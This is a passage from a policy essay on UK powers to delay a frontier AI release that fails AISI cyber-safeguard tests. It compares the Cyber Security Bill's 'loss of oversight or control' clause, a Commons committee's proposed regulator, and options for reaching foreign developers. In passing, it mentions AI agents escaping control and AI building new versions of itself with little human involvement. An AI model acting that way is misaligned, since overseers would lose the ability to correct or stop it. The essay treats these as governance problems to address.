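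Miller's *Cyber security* describes a much narrower power, a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. If an agent misbehaves but causes no incident, the company using it can choose whether to report the near miss. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

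Miller's narrower account is better supported. It fits the government's stated purpose, and Miller quotes the condition for using the power and wrote after MPs had debated the clause. Smith wrote just before the Lords were due to debate it and described the widest use that ministers might make of it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Smith focuses mainly on which companies the power could cover and Miller on when the government could use it. If the final clause is wide enough, secondary legislation could extend the power from asking questions after an incident to carrying out regular inspections.

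The disagreement hardly matters for the test case, because neither account mentions a power to delay the model's release. On Miller's reading, the government would have no power, because no agent has escaped and no incident has occurred. Even if criminals later used the model to break into a hospital's computers, they would be directing it themselves, so nobody would have lost control of it. On Smith's reading, officials might be able to demand more tests, but the developer has already let AISI test the model. It would also be hard to class the developer as a critical supplier on the basis of a model that no essential service has used yet.

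The clause would be more useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face if the agents had also disrupted a British service covered by the Bill. Officials could then require the developer to tell them what had happened.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a much stronger power when the Bill was at report stage in the Commons. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Later accounts of the Bill mention no such power. It would have been useful against an AI agent already causing damage from a British data centre, but not against an American developer that serves British customers from abroad.

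The Bill's slow progress also shows how long a new law on frontier AI might take. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and the House gave it a third reading on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Lords added the AI clause in the autumn, and MPs debated the Bill again in November. On 30 November the government was still planning to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), and ITPro called it "upcoming" the next day. Yet the Bill had started with wide support; at the end of its first full debate, Narayan said he was glad the House had welcomed it (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026)).

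### What the Commons committee recommends

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee published its report on 18 November and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

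Three of the report's ten gaps concern the powers that the test case requires. On access, the committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release. The Society for Computers & Law (SCL) adds in its summary that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access either. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access.

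The committee wants these developers to support their safety claims with evidence before release, and an independent body to examine their assessments. Developers would have to repeat an assessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. The requirement to support safety claims could matter more in the test case than any other proposal, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Anthropic's draft bill in the United States, officials would have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous. If a British developer had to show that its safeguards worked, a disputed test would count against the developer.

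The rule would work only if the model was already on the list of high-risk systems. If officials began to consider designation only when AISI reported its finding, they could easily spend the 28 days on that decision alone. A law could avoid this by designating classes of models in advance, such as those above a computing threshold.

The third gap is the power to stop AI development or release. The proposed regulator could delay or prohibit a release, and could also pause high-risk training and testing. According to SCL, the committee insists that the new safeguards apply while companies are still developing a system.

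The committee would divide the work between three bodies. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Companies would know who had set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

A regulator that also ran the tests might be reluctant to admit that a test was wrong, particularly after using the result to stop a launch. Under the committee's arrangement, AISI could correct a test without having to defend an order based on it. AISI's researchers could also keep discussing unfinished safeguards with developers' engineers, who may speak less freely to someone who can penalise their employer.

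But this separation would not be complete. If AISI told the regulator everything it learned, developers would soon treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator. The law could require AISI to report serious findings to the regulator and let it keep routine technical discussions confidential. In the test case, AISI would clearly have to report the inadequate safeguards.

Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, so they may also set thresholds too lenient to constrain any company, or delay setting them. The regulator would then have no definite limits to enforce, even with strong powers. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring ministers to publish thresholds by a fixed date and to explain to Parliament any departure from AISI's advice.

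### A duty to prevent harm

The committee thinks that no single approach will be enough. It lists five that may be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations on known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

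The duty to prevent harm would do most to cover what falls between the existing regulators, because it would apply directly to developers, whatever their models were for. Workplace safety law already puts a general duty on employers, but the Health and Safety Executive can stop an activity only when there is a risk of personal injury. The new duty could also cover stolen money, lost data and failed hospital systems.

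A literal duty to prevent harm would be impossible to fulfil, because no developer can guarantee that none of its users will commit a crime. The law would need a qualification, perhaps "so far as is reasonably practicable". If Parliament also copied the burden of proof from the 1974 Act, the developer in the test case would have to show that a four-week delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk AISI had found.

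The Bribery Act 2010 is another precedent in British law. A company commits an offence if somebody acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence applies to foreign companies that carry on part of their business in Britain, wherever the bribe is paid. A similar offence for AI could therefore cover an American developer with a London sales office. The comparison is weaker on responsibility, because a hacker who subscribes to an AI model does not act for its developer in the way a sales agent acts for an exporter.

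A bribery prosecution also comes after the bribe. If the duty to prevent harm worked the same way, it could influence the developer's decision, but nobody could use it to stop the release. The committee therefore needs both the duty and the regulator's power to delay. The duty would define what the company had to do by law, and the regulator could act on a likely breach before anyone was hurt.

### The government's position

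The government has not agreed to a bill on frontier AI. In September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent systems, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

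In his speech on 12 October he went a little further, saying the government would legislate wherever necessary and telling developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That instruction had no more legal force than the promise developers had already made in Seoul. The government also announced work on responding to serious incidents with AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it usually plans for.

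On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon build new versions of itself with little or no human involvement. He also said that attackers appeared to have used AI tools in a cyberattack that had disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

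Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

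The first of these might eventually justify a power to stop a dangerous system, but Burnham did not announce one. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI will publish proposals for international standards. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes the group's members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November.

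An international agreement makes sense for a country with few frontier developers of its own. If the United States and China accepted the same limits, Britain would not have to act alone in enforcing them against foreign companies. But getting them to accept is difficult. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

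The timetable is another problem. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, and ITPro reports that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. At one doubling every five months, that length would more than quadruple between the prime minister's statement and the summit. The Commons committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 within three months, but said seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

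Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee's report, so a reply on the proposed Bill and regulator would be due in mid-January 2027. The prime minister did not commit to either in his statement.

### Four places to put the powers

Parliament could extend the remits of existing regulators, give powers to AISI, create a new regulator, or license private organisations to verify developers' claims. The speed of each option depends on how long the authority would take to set up and how quickly it could act in the 28 days before a release.

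| Option | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider remits for existing regulators | Quickest to set up, but slow if several must agree | Strong on particular uses, thin on frontier models | Good: many already work at arm's length from ministers | Lowest, mainly extra staff |
| Powers for AISI | Quick, because the testers are already there | Strongest on models, little experience of enforcement | Weak while AISI is part of government | Moderate, for lawyers and investigators |
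| New regulator, separate from AISI | Slowest to set up, but could act fast afterwards | Would rely on AISI for testing | Good, if the law protects it from ministers | Highest, though developers could pay |
| Licensed independent verifiers | Could start before the final four weeks, but cannot issue orders | Uncertain, because the market is young | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Low for the state |

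#### Wider remits for existing regulators

Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, argued in the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a body covering every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that such a body could end up applying the same rules to hospitals and law firms without understanding how either uses AI.

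Their objection is much weaker against a regulator that deals only with frontier developers. Such a regulator would examine whether a model's safeguards against cyberattacks worked, not tell a hospital how to use a chatbot. A health regulator has no special knowledge of those safeguards.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the sector approach as adaptable and well grounded in context, but finds that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise. It suggests that advanced general-purpose models may need more central oversight. A wider remit would give regulators the powers but not, by itself, the staff to test frontier models.

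If Parliament chose one existing body, Ofcom would be the obvious candidate. It has technical staff and strong information powers, and it can ask the courts to block a foreign service. But even Ofcom would need time to prepare. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom could not enforce the first main duties, on illegal content, until March 2025. It would also have to run the new system alongside its existing work on online safety, so in the test case a small and already busy team would have four weeks to deal with one of the world's largest companies.

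#### Powers for AISI

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. After the 2024 election, the government considered a less ambitious plan. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the plan would have put companies' voluntary commitments into law and made AISI an arm's-length body, giving it some distance from ministers.

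Under this option, the team that found the weak safeguards in the test case could draft the order the same day, without having to explain the results to a second organisation. The staff would also be hard to assemble anywhere else. According to the Associated Press, AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, which would make it roughly $80 million.

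However, AISI would be investigator, expert witness and judge in the same dispute. An appeal court could correct its mistakes, but perhaps not within four weeks. Developers would also have a reason to give AISI only what the law required, whereas some now give it models with the safeguards removed. Parliament could partly solve this by making access compulsory, but it could not make a company's engineers volunteer the weakness that worried them most.

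AISI would also have to become much more independent of government. Ministers speak for it, and the prime minister plans to use its expertise in diplomacy. If he were trying to win American support for the Manchester Compact, an AISI order against an American company would look like a political decision even if sound evidence supported it.

#### A new regulator

A separate regulator would deal with most of these objections, which is why the Commons committee prefers it. Its main disadvantage is delay: if the government introduced a bill in the next session and it moved as slowly as the cyber bill, the regulator might not be working before 2028 or 2029. Ministers would then have to appoint its leaders, and it would compete with AISI and the developers for the same few specialists.

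The second problem is smaller than it seems. A regulator that relied on AISI for testing would mainly need lawyers, investigators and enough engineers to question AISI's results. It could stay small because there are few frontier developers.

Cost is not a strong objection either. If the regulator cost as much as AISI, about $80 million a year, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $16 million, which is 0.04 per cent of a $40 billion turnover. Financial firms already fund the FCA through fees. However, a regulator funded by five companies would need protection from threats to withhold the money.

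To shorten the dangerous period before the regulator opens, Parliament could also let a minister order 14-day delays that only a judge could extend. The regulator could take over this power later. The minister's involvement would make early orders more political, but requiring a judge to approve extensions would limit the harm. This seems better than leaving Britain without a stop power for two years or giving AISI a role that would be hard to take away.

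#### Licensed independent verifiers

Private verifiers could take over much of the routine work. The Commons committee wants the regulator to be able to require independent verification of safety claims, and it sees AI testing and assurance as a possible export industry. The government has promised more details of its support for AI verification. California has already passed laws on verifiers.

The British market for AI assurance is still developing. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the technology industry's trade body, cites a government roadmap from September 2025, a consortium working on professional standards, and a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. It argues that organisations could reuse the same evidence instead of paying for repeated checks. This would especially help with foreign developers, who could submit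 one assessment in several countries.

But techUK is writing mainly about electricity, water and transport companies that buy AI systems. A firm that can check how a water company uses AI may not be able to tell whether a frontier model will help a skilled hacker. Few organisations outside AISI and the developers can test for this, and those that can may depend on developers for work.

A verifier also cannot stop a release by itself. If one had examined the model in the test case two months earlier, the developer might have discovered the weak safeguards in time to fix them. But if the developer had discovered them and decided to release the model anyway, an authority would still have needed the power to object. Licensed verifiers are therefore best used alongside a regulator, which could assign them to companies and revoke the licences of verifiers that did poor work.

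### Reaching developers abroad

None of the four bodies would have authority over a company's servers in California, so they would have to rely mainly on the company's wish to sell in Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that this wish has limits. Smith reports that the research found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US.

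Smith blames regulatory friction and fears that new powers would make it worse. British organisations depend on foreign models, including for defence against attacks. Smith cites a flaw that people using OpenAI's tools found in October in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70 per cent of websites use. If British security teams receive these tools weeks after everyone else, attackers elsewhere may find such flaws first.

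The figures do not show how much of the delay comes from safety rules. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. Data protection and online safety law might account for some of it, and companies may launch in their largest market first for commercial reasons. The EU's figure is four percentage points higher, which gives a rough idea of what stricter rules might add, though some or all of the difference may come from the EU's different privacy, competition and language requirements rather than the AI Act.

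If a British law had the same effect as the whole of that difference, companies would delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred. Whether that is too many depends on which models are affected. The law might be worth having if it delayed one model with dangerously weak safeguards and three others by a few days, but it would be a poor law if it delayed four harmless models because of paperwork.

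The figures also show that developers already leave Britain out of some launches. This makes a short British delay easier for them to comply with, but it weakens the threat of being kept off the British market, because a company that sometimes chooses to skip that market will not redesign a model for the whole world just to avoid skipping it again.

Any of the four schemes would therefore need extra rules for foreign companies. Britain could require them to appoint a local representative before selling their models, as the EU does. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that transparency should be a condition of operating in the UK. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition too. If a company ignored an order, a court could block its service or forbid British businesses to pay for it, as it already can at Ofcom's request.

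A regulator could apply such conditions more easily than a verifier or AISI in its present form. An existing regulator would have an advantage only if Parliament chose one with experience of foreign companies. An independent regulator might also find it easier to act against an American company than a minister who was negotiating with the US government at the time.

Open-weight models are much harder to regulate. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them and that they are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. A British authority could not stop a company in China from publishing one, but it could forbid British data centres to host the model or British companies to build it into their products. That would protect some customers from a faulty model, but criminals could still run their own copies.

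### The test case in Britain

Suppose Parliament has created the committee's regulator, the developer is in San Francisco, and AISI reports its finding on day 1. The regulator gives the developer a week to show that its safeguards work. The developer submits its own tests, AISI explains why they are inadequate, and the regulator orders a delay on day 14. A judge still has two weeks to hear an urgent appeal.

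The developer can obey by closing the model to British accounts and still release it everywhere else on day 28. A criminal in another country could then use it against a British hospital, and a criminal in Manchester may be able to do the same by disguising his location. The hospital's security team, if it obeys the law, has to wait for access unless the order exempts vetted defenders.

The order would protect Britain much more if it persuaded the developer to delay the release everywhere. The company might do so to avoid explaining to American customers why a British regulator had found the model unsafe. The regulator could also send its evidence to the EU's AI Office, which might use it to justify interim measures, and to the US Commerce Department. Both control access to much larger markets. AISI's reputation would matter a great deal, because foreign officials are more likely to act on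 a test they trust.

Google DeepMind would be in a different position because its headquarters are in London. If the people deciding on a release worked there, Parliament could forbid them to approve it anywhere in the world. The order would be as effective as one from Washington, at least until DeepMind's American parent, Alphabet, moved the decision to California.
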